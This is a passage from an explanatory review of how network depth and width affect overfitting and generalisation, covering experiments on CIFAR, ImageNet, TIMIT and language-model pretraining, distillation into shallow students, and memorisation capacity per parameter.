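| Expansion factor | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-100 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 86.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 89.1% | 61.2% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 | 88.0% | 61.5% |

Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, rose by as much as 6.5 points but fell at the highest expansion factor. On ImageNet, doubling the linear layers raised accuracy from 57.3% to 59.1% for the eight-layer AlexNet, but only from 67.3% to 67.7% for the 18-layer ResNet-18. Expansion lowered accuracy for ResNet-34 and deeper ResNets. Huh and colleagues infer that networks that are already deep do not benefit from a stronger bias towards low rank.

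This is some of the best evidence that depth can improve prediction at a fixed capacity. Structural regularisation cannot explain the gain, because the extra layers do not rule out any functions. Huh and colleagues report the best test accuracy reached at any point during training, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic, but they did the same for the original network.

Low rank may not be the whole explanation. Penalising effective rank directly gave no improvement on CIFAR-10 and only 0.2 points on CIFAR-100, whereas doubling the linear layers gave 2.2 and 4.2 points. Starting from low-rank weights made almost no difference. Extra linear layers also change the steps gradient descent takes and can speed up training, so part of the gain may come from a better path to the solution.

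### Whether narrower networks overfit less

With a fixed number of units or weights, deeper networks have to be narrower. If narrow networks overfit less, this alone could give deep networks an advantage. However, Neyshabur and colleagues found that test error kept falling as they widened networks beyond what was needed to fit the data, which is evidence against the idea that narrow networks overfit less.

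Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether wider networks do better because they can represent the true labels more accurately. They trained a small network, with four hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and replaced all the labels with its predictions, so that a network of that size could represent the target exactly. Wider networks still did better on new images. This remained true when the researchers assigned random labels to 5% of the examples, which should have encouraged the extra units to memorise noise.

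They explain this by analogy with linear networks. Limiting the number of hidden units limits the rank, but a learner can instead limit the sum of squared weights. At depth 2 this amounts to limiting the sum of the singular values, which allows many directions as long as most have little influence. In practice this often works better than a hard limit on rank. Extra hidden units then do no harm, and can help by allowing a fit with smaller weights.

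Later work found that, as width increases, test error often falls at first, rises to a peak near the width at which the network can just fit the training data, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern "double descent" in 2019.

Ordinary linear regression shows how the peak arises. Suppose there are 100 training examples with noisy outputs and independent, normally distributed inputs. When several settings of the weights fit equally well, the learner takes the one with the smallest weights. The table gives the average test error that the training noise adds, as a multiple of the noise variance.

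| Number of weights | Added test error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With 100 weights, only one setting fits all 100 examples, and it often needs very large weights to match the noise. With 1,000 weights there are many perfect fits, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise over so many of them that it hardly affects new predictions. Making a model near the peak either smaller or larger can therefore reduce the error from noise. The table leaves out the error from failing to recover the true relationship, and that error can increase with the number of weights.

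The best evidence in favour of narrow networks comes from models in which width does not affect capacity. *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* (Pleiss and Cunningham, 2021) studies deep Gaussian processes, which replace each unit with a random function that can take almost any shape. Even a model with one unit per layer can approximate any continuous function, so adding units does not let the model represent more functions.

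They proved that, as its layers become infinitely wide, such a model turns into an ordinary single-layer Gaussian process. Like a network in the kernel regime, this process cannot learn features. In one example with a noisy step as the target, a model with one unit per layer reproduced the jump, but wider models increasingly smoothed it out. The best width in their experiments was often one or two.

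Ordinary networks need more units to have enough capacity. When Pleiss and Cunningham trained them with weight decay, the best width was at most 16 hidden units on datasets with few inputs and up to 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10 it was about 500 for sufficiently deep networks. Test performance got worse beyond these widths. Weight decay matters here because it corresponds to the theory's assumption that the weights have a normal prior distribution. With little or no weight decay, the pattern does not necessarily hold.

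Zhang and Sompolinsky (2024), in *When narrower is better*, found a similar effect in networks made of parallel branches whose outputs add up, much as in a residual network. Their main model has linear branches and one output, so a branch with a single hidden unit can represent everything a wide one can. They used Bayesian learning, which averages over all settings of the weights and gives more influence to those that fit the data and have small weights.

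In one test, a "teacher" network with two branches of different strengths produced the training data. A network with four hidden units per branch recovered both strengths, while one with 1,024 gave the branches almost equal strengths. The preference for small weights pushes the branches towards equal strength, and its influence grows with the number of hidden units, while the influence of the data grows with the number of examples. In this theory, a network is narrow when it has far fewer hidden units than training examples.

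Narrow networks did not always predict better than wide ones. The error of the average prediction rose with width, but the variation around that average fell with width when the preference for small weights was strong. Narrow networks therefore did at least as well as wide ones mainly when the error of the average prediction made up most of the total error. Zhang and Sompolinsky also found that this error rose with width on Cora, a dataset of linked research papers.

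These results mostly concern different situations. Extra width can hurt a network that already has enough capacity if strong weight decay or Bayesian averaging keeps it close to the wide limit, where it stops learning features. Width tends to help when gradient descent continues well past interpolation without such a penalty. This benefit seems to require gradient descent, since Peleg and Hein found none in random networks. However, Neyshabur and colleagues also tried weight decay, with 2,000 training images, and wider networks still did better. Their images had 100 inputs, so their networks may have needed more units to reach sufficient capacity than networks trained on Pleiss and Cunningham's small datasets.

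The deep Gaussian processes and linear branches can represent the same functions at every width, so the predictive benefit of narrow networks in these cases comes from how the learner selects among those functions, not from the architecture excluding bad ones.

### When low rank causes underfitting

A hard limit on rank prevents a network from fitting a target of higher rank. Suppose a linear target has singular values 1 and 1, the inputs vary equally in all directions, and a hidden layer has only one unit. The network can reproduce at most one of the two output directions, so it loses half of the target's variation, and neither more examples nor more layers can recover it.

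Non-linear networks have a similar limit. If the first hidden layer has fewer units than there are inputs, the input can change in at least one direction without affecting any unit, so the output stays the same. *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (Yang, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) surveys how wide the hidden layers must be for a network of unlimited depth to approximate every continuous function. With any type of unit, the minimum width is at least the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is larger. For ReLU networks, it is between one more than the number of inputs and the total number of inputs and outputs. With MNIST's 784 pixels and ten classes, that means between 785 and 794 units in the widest hidden layer.

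Much narrower networks work well on MNIST, because real images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways and the task does not require approximating every function. A narrow layer does not hurt performance if it discards only irrelevant variation. The architecture alone cannot ensure this, because the directions that matter have to be learned in training.

Depth can cause underfitting even when the layers are wide enough. Huh and colleagues trained ReLU networks of up to about 60 layers on linear targets with ranks from 1 to 64. Shallow networks fitted the training data perfectly, but the training error of deeper ones rose with their depth and the rank of the target. They tried many training settings and could not remove the effect, although a better optimiser might. Such a network may have a small generalisation gap simply because it has not learned the training data.

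## Training experiments that vary depth and width

Experiments that compare networks of different depths need to report training error as well as test error, because a network that has failed to fit its training data may otherwise seem to have overfitted. In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021), shallow convolutional networks had the lowest test errors on three image datasets, including CIFAR-100. They also had the lowest training errors, so the deeper networks did worse because they fitted the training data less well, not because they overfitted.

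The results also depend on whether the experimenters fixed the number of weights or the width.

### The same number of weights

In statistics, a model's degrees of freedom measure how strongly its predictions for the training examples depend on the labels of those same examples. Gao and Jojic (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this measure to networks that sort inputs into classes. The label of a training example is then a list of numbers, 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and the network's output is a list of probabilities. Suppose someone raises one number in one label very slightly and trains the network again. The sensitivity is the resulting change in the matching probability, divided by the change in the label. The degrees of freedom are the sum of the sensitivities over all examples and all classes but one. (The last class adds nothing new,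 because the probabilities add up to 1.)

With 5,000 examples in four classes, a model that ignored the labels would have no degrees of freedom, and one that reproduced every label exactly, with a sensitivity of 1 each time, would have 5,000 × 3 = 15,000. Gao and Jojic checked their method on logistic regression, which has no hidden layer and has as many degrees of freedom as parameters. Their estimates were very close to the true numbers.

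The measure is useful because it predicts a generalisation gap. Labels are partly a matter of chance, and a model that follows each label closely also follows the part that will not recur. Define the loss on an example as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. Then, on average,

**test loss − training loss ≈ degrees of freedom / n**

With 5,000 examples and 50 degrees of freedom, the gap in loss is about 0.01. The formula is an approximation, and "test" here means drawing new labels for the same inputs. The formula therefore doesn't cover the additional errors a network may make on unseen inputs.

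Changing one label at a time would take thousands of training runs. Gao and Jojic instead change all the labels at once by tiny random amounts and retrain from the same random seed. They multiply each change in output by the random number used to change the matching label, add up the results, and divide by the size of the changes. The influence of the other labels cancels out on average, so one extra training run is enough for an estimate.

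They first tried this on a nine-parameter network that had learned to detect when exactly one input is 1, and found four degrees of freedom. They attribute the difference to training, which makes some of the weights vary together. A simpler reason to expect four is that the network has only four possible inputs, so four numbers describe everything it can do.

In their main experiment, Gao and Jojic trained fully connected networks with one to four hidden layers of equal width. A random network with 30 inputs generated the first dataset. The networks trained on it had 10 to 100 units per hidden layer and roughly one degree of freedom for every 100 parameters. Among networks with the same number of parameters, the deeper ones had fewer degrees of freedom. The ordering was the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images from each and widths from 100 to 700 units.

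This is the closest experimental counterpart to Baldi and Vershynin's claim about a fixed number of weights. However, the cause may be narrower layers rather than depth itself, as in their formula. On MNIST, a network with one hidden layer of 700 units has 555,800 weights and a network with four hidden layers of 300 units each has 508,200, so the deeper network is less than half as wide. Gao and Jojic also found that degrees of freedom increase with width.

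The result also reflects the training method as much as the architecture. All the networks had sigmoid units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. They were pre-trained layer by layer, with each layer learning to reconstruct corrupted inputs, and then trained with weight decay. Changing the weight decay very strongly affected the degrees of freedom on all three datasets. Gradients also tend to shrink as they pass back through sigmoid layers, so the deeper networks may have followed the labels less closely simply because their early layers learned less. Each estimate came from a single random change to the labels, although using the same change and seeds for every network made the comparisons less noisy.

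To test whether degrees of freedom help to choose between networks, Gao and Jojic added the predicted gap to the training loss and compared the total with the loss on held-out data. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly, with correlations of about 0.99 on each dataset. When they used the number of parameters instead, the correlations were between −0.67 and −0.95, so the networks with the most parameters tended to predict best. Counting parameters therefore overstates how much these networks overfit. The 0.99 correlations are weaker evidence that degrees of freedom rank networks by their gap, because the total includes the training loss, which may account for much of the ranking.

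Sa-Couto, Ramos and Wichert (2022), in *The Smooth Output Assumption*, compared depths without pre-training and with other units. They shrank the MNIST images to 7 × 7 pixels and trained on only 1,000 of them, which left 59,000 for testing. Their 36 networks had one to six hidden layers and came in six sizes, from about 1,000 to 14,000 parameters. At the largest size, one network had a single hidden layer of 234 units and another had six layers of 47.

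Sa-Couto and colleagues measured each network's "output sharpness", which is how much the outputs change when the inputs change slightly. Sharper networks did worse on the test images, with a correlation between sharpness and test accuracy of −0.90 for tanh units and −0.76 for ReLUs. Sharpness also fell as depth increased. The researchers' explanation is that each layer multiplies the effect of a small input change by the slope of its units, which is usually between 0 and 1, so more layers should shrink the effect further.

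The explanation describes only a tendency, because each layer also multiplies the change by its weights, which can make it larger, and an active ReLU has a slope of exactly 1. The claim that depth improves prediction also rests on two separate correlations, between depth and sharpness and between sharpness and accuracy, among networks that differ in size as well as depth. Mingard and colleagues found the opposite trend for tanh networks, but their deeper networks also had more weights.

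### The same weights in every layer

Sharing weights between layers lets researchers vary depth while keeping the width and the number of weights the same. In *Understanding Deep Architectures using a Recursive Convolutional Network*, Eigen, Rolfe and colleagues (2013) built convolutional networks in which every layer after the first uses the same weights, so adding a layer to such a "tied" network adds no parameters. They trained both these and ordinary, untied versions on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of single digits from house numbers, without dropout, weight decay or altered copies of the images.

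On both datasets, tied networks generally did better with more layers. On CIFAR-10, however, test error rose again with eight layers after the first, while training error was still falling. Eigen and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to overfitting, which increased with depth without any increase in width or in the number of weights.

The untied networks followed a similar pattern. Among those with the same number of parameters, deeper networks usually had lower test error, but on CIFAR-10 the error increased beyond four layers. With about 195,000 parameters, for example, a network can have, after its first layer, one layer of 108 feature maps, three layers of 71, or eight of about 47. A feature map is the output of one filter across the whole image.

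The improvement up to that point does not necessarily mean that deeper networks overfitted less. Adding layers, feature maps or parameters tended to reduce both errors, especially the training error, so the generalisation gap may have widened even as predictions improved. Depth seems to have helped in this experiment by letting the network fit the images better, rather than by reducing overfitting, the benefit expected from structural regularisation.

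Eigen and colleagues could also separate width from the number of weights. They compared pairs of tied and untied networks with the same number of layers and nearly the same number of parameters, such as a tied network with 108 feature maps and an untied one with 71. The networks in each pair performed about the same. Width therefore made no difference by itself, at least between 16 and 256 feature maps, and is unlikely to explain the effect of depth at a fixed number of weights. This result applies to convolutional layers and to test error, and it does not settle what caused the drop in Gao and Jojic's degrees of freedom. All these networks also shrank the image only once, after the first layer, whereas most convolutional networks do so several times.

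### Reading street numbers

An experiment at Google more strongly supports the idea that shallow networks overfit sooner. In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) trained networks to read house numbers of up to five digits from photographs, counting an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The public dataset has about 200,000 numbers. The best network had eleven hidden layers and read 96.03% of the test numbers correctly.

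Goodfellow and colleagues found that accuracy increased with depth. To test whether the extra weights were responsible, they also enlarged the shallower networks, but these never reached the accuracy of the deep ones. They attribute this "primarily" to overfitting. A set of study notes titled *Deep Feedforward Networks* gives figures for a similar pattern, with shallow models overfitting at around 20 million parameters and deep ones still improving beyond 60 million. Goodfellow and colleagues do not state these thresholds in their text, so the numbers are best treated as a rough guide.

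The suggested reason for the advantage is that the task has stages. The early layers can find the number in the picture and separate its digits, and the later layers can then recognise them. The task is therefore a practical example of the staged targets for which theory predicts a benefit from depth, and the result may not carry over to tasks without such stages. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks like theirs have a very high capacity and need a great deal of data, and they did not regard their network as protected against overfitting. On the public dataset, they used dropout and randomly shifted copies of the images. On an internal collection of tens of millions of numbers, overfitting was slight enough that they left both out.

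### Shallow networks that imitate deep ones

A shallow network may do worse than a deep one with as many weights because no setting of its weights gives an equally good function, or because such a setting exists but training on the labels does not find it. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) tried to distinguish these explanations by training shallow networks to imitate deep ones.

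They first trained a deep "teacher" on the original labels, then trained a shallow "student" to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The student learned from the teacher's raw scores rather than the probabilities calculated from them, because the scores contain more detail. For example, a teacher may give a picture a probability of 0.9999 of being a cat, 0.00004 of being a dog and 0.000000002 of being a truck. A student that learns from the probabilities can almost ignore the last two. The corresponding scores are 30, 20 and 10, which clearly show that the picture looks much more like a dog than a truck.

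Ba and Caruana's main test used TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech in which the task is to identify the sounds. The student networks trained only on the 1.1 million short stretches of speech in the training set. The parameter counts are the ones Ba and Caruana give.

| Network | Trained on | Parameters (million) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 8,000 | Labels | 12 | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 | Labels | 100 | 23.0% |
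| One hidden layer of 400,000 | Labels | 180 | 23.6% |
| Three hidden layers of 2,000 | Labels | 12 | 21.9% |
| Convolutional layer and three hidden layers | Labels | 13 | 19.5% |
| Nine convolutional networks combined (teacher) | Labels | 125 | 18.5% |
| One hidden layer of 8,000 | Teacher's scores | 12 | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer of 400,000 | Teacher's scores | 180 | 20.0% |

When trained on the labels, the shallow networks did worse than the fully connected deep network, and giving them fifteen times as many parameters did not help. When trained to imitate the teacher, the shallow network with 8,000 units slightly outperformed that deep network. It may have had fewer weights than the table gives, because Ba and Caruana put 250 linear units between the input and the hidden layer to speed up training, and the layer sizes then imply only about 4 million weights. The linear units limit the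 rank of the connections into the hidden layer, so they can only reduce what the shallow network can compute.

A lack of capacity therefore cannot explain why the shallow network did worse on TIMIT when trained on labels. Ba and Caruana report that, even with dropout, shallow networks trained on the original labels began to overfit before they became as accurate as the deep networks. They regard imitating a teacher as a form of regularisation. The teacher can reduce the effect of mistakes in the labels, and its scores give the student far more information about each example than a single label does.

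This is direct evidence that a shallow network can overfit more than a deep one with the same number of weights, but it does not establish why. Ba and Caruana suspect that current training methods suit deep networks better, and that better methods could close much of the difference. But the student's success proves only that the shallow architecture can compute at least one good function. The same architecture may also allow many more bad ones that fit the labels, as Baldi and Vershynin's account would suggest.

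Their results on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret because the students differed from the deep networks in both W and n. Networks without convolution did poorly at any depth, so the students had one convolutional layer before a hidden layer of 30,000 units. A student trained to imitate four deep networks had an error of 14.2%, compared with 21.8% for the same architecture trained on labels and 12.0% for the best single deep network. But the student had about 30 times as many weights as a single deep network, and it learned from a million additional images that the four deep networks had labelled.

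Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, repeated the test with matched numbers of parameters. Their teacher combined 16 deep convolutional networks and reached 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The students had 1, 3.16, 10 or 31.6 million parameters. The researchers used an automatic search to choose the training settings and layer widths for each kind of student, so that poor tuning would not disadvantage the shallow ones. The table gives the accuracy of the students that imitated the teacher.

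| Student | 1 million parameters | 10 million | 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, no convolution | 65.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Two hidden layers, no convolution | 66.2% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| Five hidden layers, no convolution | 66.4% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| One convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Two convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| Four convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

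The smallest student with two convolutional layers did better than the largest with one, with about a thirtieth of the parameters. Among students without convolution, two hidden layers did better than one, but at the larger sizes five did worse than two. Much of the apparent effect of depth therefore depends on what the added layers do. Each added convolutional layer lets the network combine local patterns into larger ones, which suits photographs, whereas a fully connected layer has no such advantage.

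Urban and colleagues also trained convolutional networks with 10 million parameters on the original labels.

| Convolutional layers | Trained on labels | Imitating the teacher | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 87.3% | 2.7 points |
| 2 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 91.2% | 91.9% | 0.7 points |
| 4 | 91.8% | 92.6% | 0.8 points |

Imitation helped the shallowest network most, but it reduced the difference between the one-layer and four-layer networks only from 7.2 points to 5.3. Better training targets therefore removed about a quarter of the difference, and that part may have been due to overfitting.

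The rest looks more like underfitting. Dropout and weight decay usually help a network that overfits, but in preliminary tests they lowered the students' accuracy by several points. A shallow student of this size may be unable to represent the teacher's function, or gradient descent may be unable to find the right weights. A failed imitation is consistent with both explanations, however careful the search. Either way, depth probably helped on CIFAR-10 in this experiment mostly by improving the fit to the target, whereas Ba and Caruana's shallow networks overfitted on TIMIT.

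### The same width and more layers

Increasing depth at a fixed width can worsen test performance even when training succeeds. In *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2021) trained ResNets with 10 to 100 layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. The first of the four stages had 16, 32 or 64 channels, and the number doubled at each later stage. In the deepest networks, most layers were in the third stage.

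At each of the three widths, test loss fell at first and then rose as the networks became deeper. All these networks interpolated the training images, so underfitting did not cause the rise. Networks with only eight channels in the first stage did not reach zero training loss even at large depths, and their test loss levelled off without clearly rising. Nichani and colleagues suggest that many other studies found only benefits from depth because their networks did not interpolate.

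Simpler convolutional networks without shortcut connections gave a similar result on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with small images. Test accuracy fell beyond a certain depth, in some cases to the level of a wide fully connected network or below. The extra layers seem to have undone the benefit of convolution. Test loss also increased with depth for 32-channel ResNets trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10.

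These findings are compatible with Gao and Jojic's, because the number of weights was not fixed. At a width of 64 channels, the layer sizes imply about 5 million weights for the 10-layer network and about 60 million for the 100-layer one. Gao and Jojic found fewer degrees of freedom in deeper networks only after matching the number of weights. They also tested at most four hidden layers, and Sa-Couto and colleagues at most six, so neither experiment could have revealed a rise that starts at greater depth.

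However, the additional weights alone do not explain the rise in test loss. Nichani and colleagues found that widening a ResNet, which also adds weights, reduced test loss in networks that already interpolated their training data. Eigen and colleagues' tied networks overfitted at eight layers with no additional weights. Depth can therefore be harmful in itself, and matching the number of weights does not guarantee that a deeper network will overfit less.

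The turning point also does not appear in every experiment with ResNets. Li and Xu found the smallest generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 in their deepest network, which had 110 layers. The results may differ partly because Nichani and colleagues used only half of the training images and measured squared loss instead of the share of wrong answers. Loss can rise when a network becomes more confident in its mistakes, even if it does not make more of them. Differences in architecture and training could also have moved the turning point beyond the depths that Li and Xu tested.

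### Why too much depth can hurt a convolutional network

To rule out the effects of width and random starting weights, Nichani and colleagues also studied infinitely wide convolutional networks in the kernel regime, which fit the training data exactly at every depth. They used 250 images of planes and 250 of trucks from CIFAR-10. As depth increased, test loss again fell and then rose. Bietti and Bach had left open whether depth matters for convolutional networks in this regime, and in this experiment it did.

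The effect is easiest to follow when the units are linear. The kernel then compares two images by multiplying each pixel of one by each pixel of the other and taking a weighted sum of the products, with a weight for each pair of positions. Depth changes these weights. One example is a network that averages its final layer and takes images with a single row of pixels.

1. With no convolutional layers, every pair of positions has the same weight. The kernel can then compare only the average brightness of the two images.
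2. Each convolutional layer replaces a pair's weight with the sum of three weights: its own, that of the pair one step to the left and that of the pair one step to the right. Pairs that extend beyond the edge of the image count as zero.
3. Two positions that are far apart have little room to move before one of them leaves the image. Their weight therefore grows more slowly than that of positions close together.
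4. After very many layers, only pairs with the same position in both images have any noticeable weight. The kernel then compares the images pixel by pixel and ignores how neighbouring pixels relate to one another.

In a row of 28 pixels, for example, the kernel's weight on two pixels ten positions apart eventually shrinks by about 0.5% per layer relative to its weight on a pixel paired with itself. After 500 layers, the first weight is about 7% of the second. At moderate depth, the kernel combines pixels over moderate distances, which recognising objects usually requires.

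Nichani and colleagues tested this on the MNIST digits 0 and 1. They chose 100 images, worked out a linear rule that labels all of them correctly, and fitted the kernel to ten images at a time. The loss over all 100 was lowest at about the depth where the kernel's weights best matched the correct rule. They also proved that moving the kernel towards the correct rule reduces the part of the error not caused by label noise.

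This account differs from their remark that the capacity of deep networks causes the rise. The kernels fit the training data at every depth, and depth changes which of the possible fits they produce. Depth acts here as a soft bias that can become too strong, as it does with low rank.

The linear account is incomplete because it depends on the edges of the image. If the image wraps around, so that a filter leaving on the right re-enters on the left, no pair drops out and the linear kernel is the same at every depth. But Nichani and colleagues found that test loss still falls and then rises with depth for ReLU kernels on wrapped images, so something other than the edges must cause it there. Trained ResNets also learn features, which fixed kernels do not.

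## Depth and width in large models and on limited data

Image networks usually train on the same pictures many times, whereas large language models train on most texts about once. These language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that each contain an attention step and a small feed-forward network. Researchers call each block a layer, so a 16-layer transformer has several times that many layers of weights. A transformer's width is the number of values that represent each token (a word or part of a word) between blocks.

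### Fresh text and repeated text

A language model learns to predict the next token. Its loss is again the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct token, averaged over a text. When a model first processes a text, its weights do not yet depend on that text, so its loss there is a fair estimate of its loss on new text from the same source. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains that this is why theorists can treat training tokens as fresh samples when data are abundant.

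The model may retain a little of the text afterwards. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model they cite can store only about 0.002 bits per training token, so memorisation can barely lower the average loss on the training text.

Morris and colleagues also tested whether a low loss can be used to identify the texts a model was trained on. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 19 million training samples, this worked almost perfectly, scoring 96 where guessing scores 50. With 171 million samples, the score was only 55.

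Models can overfit again when their training data is repeated. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, trained models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same 100 million tokens ten times. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the largest model could store about 50 bits for each of those tokens, while 16 bits are enough to specify any token in its vocabulary. With weight decay fixed, making the models larger eventually raised their loss on new text.

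Other studies also found that repeating data is riskier for larger models. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), loss under heavy repetition first improved and then rose sharply, and larger models had a narrower safe range. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that strong weight decay reduced overfitting by about 70%. According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), batch size also matters. These findings concern total model size. Chen and colleagues increased width and depth together, so their results on size cannot separate the effects of each.

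### Deep and narrow or shallow and wide

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues varied the depth and width of language models while holding the number of parameters constant. They concluded that, within reasonable limits, shape had only a weak effect on loss.

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, tested a wider range of depths, starting from a single layer. They offset the parameters in the extra layers by narrowing the feed-forward networks, and left the attention steps unchanged. They trained every model on about 131 billion tokens. The table compares the models' perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a value of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

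| Parameters | Best number of layers | Perplexity with one layer, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 5 | 1.59 times |
| 134 million | 12 | 1.86 times |
| 374 million | 24 | 1.99 times |

Most of the improvement came from the first few layers. Perplexity began to rise again once the feed-forward networks became narrower than the layers feeding into them, because such a network has to discard some of its input.

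Petty and colleagues then tested generalisation to new combinations, as distinct from test loss on familiar kinds of text. They trained the models further on tasks such as translating sentences into logical formulas. A test sentence might use "hedgehog" as an object when the training sentences had used it only as a subject. Deeper models did better, although on the translation task the benefit levelled off after four to six layers.

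Deeper models might have done better only because they were better language models. To rule this out, the researchers compared models at points in training where they had equal perplexity, and again where they had equal loss on familiar kinds of sentences. The deeper models still did better on new combinations, but mainly when these put familiar words in familiar structures. Even the largest deep models failed on new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training.

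More recent comparisons start from deeper models. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of connecting layers in models with about 400 million parameters, trained on 8 billion tokens with the learning rate tuned for each design. In the standard design, Pre-LN, each layer adds its output to a running total. Hyper-connections keep several running totals and mix them, while full attention residuals let each layer select from the outputs of all earlier layers. The table gives the loss on held-out text.

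| Connections | 16 layers, width 1,216 | 32 layers, width 896 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (Pre-LN) | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 |

Extra depth raised the perplexity of the standard models by about 2% and lowered that of the other two designs by about 3%. These two designs kept improving up to 70 layers. A narrower model needs fewer parameters to convert tokens into vectors and back, which leaves more for its layers. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the number of parameters in the layers fixed, and both designs still improved with depth.

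These differences are weak evidence about overfitting. Because so little of the training data is repeated, the generalisation gap is small for every model shape, and held-out loss mostly reflects how well a model has learned the language.

### What the later layers contribute

The standard design may gain little from depth because its later layers contribute little. The running total grows from layer to layer, so each new output changes it proportionally less. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that layers in the second half of the language models it tested do not build further on the intermediate results of earlier layers. Deeper models seemed to spread the same computation over more layers.

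Wang and colleagues measured this in their 32-layer models by skipping one layer and recording how much each later layer's contribution changed. Among the last three quarters of the layers, the change was large in about 1% of pairs in the standard model, 7% with hyper-connections and 16% with full attention residuals. Swapping two layers changed the loss by more than 15% in about 8% of cases in the standard model, 35% with hyper-connections and 46% with full attention residuals. Many late layers in the standard model are therefore nearly interchangeable, and the model uses fewer successive steps than it has layers.

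The best ratio of width to depth follows from how quickly each reduces the loss. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) assumes that the reducible loss is a/width + b/layers, where a and b are constants, and that the number of parameters is about 12 × width² × layers. For a fixed number of parameters, the loss is then lowest when

**width / layers = a / 2b**

At this point, limited width contributes twice as much to the loss as limited depth, and the best ratio stays the same as models grow. Several well-known model families have ratios close to the one the paper predicts. The formula assumes that the loss from limited depth falls in proportion to 1/layers, a pattern that *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) links to the similarity of most layers. A design that uses its layers better could have a different b, and so a different best ratio.

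The best measured ratio of width to depth varies between studies. Wang and colleagues' standard models did best at a ratio of 76, the shallowest shape they tried. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) studied models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and found the lowest loss at about 42 and generally higher losses at about 10. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) argues for wider models, but it tested only models with the standard connections and trained them with a single random seed.

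The effect of depth can also depend on model size. *Depth Memory* (2026) reports that hyper-connections no longer improved with depth at 1.6 billion parameters. The paper's new design worked best at 400 million parameters with shapes that were neither very deep nor very wide, but it improved steadily with depth at 1.6 billion.

### Bits stored per parameter

If deep, narrow transformers could memorise less than shallow, wide ones of the same size, structural regularisation might still protect them when data are scarce. Morris and colleagues' measurements on random sequences allow a rough test. The table pairs their models of similar size.

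| Layers | Width | Parameters | Bits per parameter, 32-bit training | Bits per parameter, 16-bit training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 185,000 | 3.92 | 3.74 |
| 8 | 32 | 169,000 | 3.02 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 128 | 469,000 | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| 8 | 64 | 535,000 | 3.83 | 3.19 |
| 1 | 256 | 1,330,000 | 3.12 | 2.88 |
| 4 | 128 | 1,060,000 | 3.78 | 3.53 |
| 2 | 256 | 2,120,000 | 4.01 | 3.66 |
| 8 | 128 | 1,860,000 | 3.89 | 3.49 |

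The shallower model stored more per parameter in five of the eight comparisons and the deeper one in three, so depth has no consistent effect. The paired models also differ in where their parameters are. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table that turns tokens into vectors holds about 70% of the parameters in the first model and about 40% in the second.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models store of facts rather than random sequences. They generated biographies of imaginary people, with attributes such as birthplace and employer drawn at random. Each person's attributes contain about 47.6 bits. With 10 million people, the name adds about 4 bits per person, for a total of roughly 516 million bits. They used a model's remaining loss on the names and attributes to estimate how much of this information it had learned.

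After training on each fact 1,000 times, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. No model exceeded 2.3 bits, and models with only one layer stored slightly less than the others. Training time had a much larger effect than shape, since models trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter.

These figures are far below the function count for wide threshold networks. Under that formula, narrowing every layer from 256 units to 32 would cut the bits per weight to an eighth, but in Morris and colleagues' one-layer transformers, the same narrowing raised storage from 3.12 to 4.23 bits per parameter.

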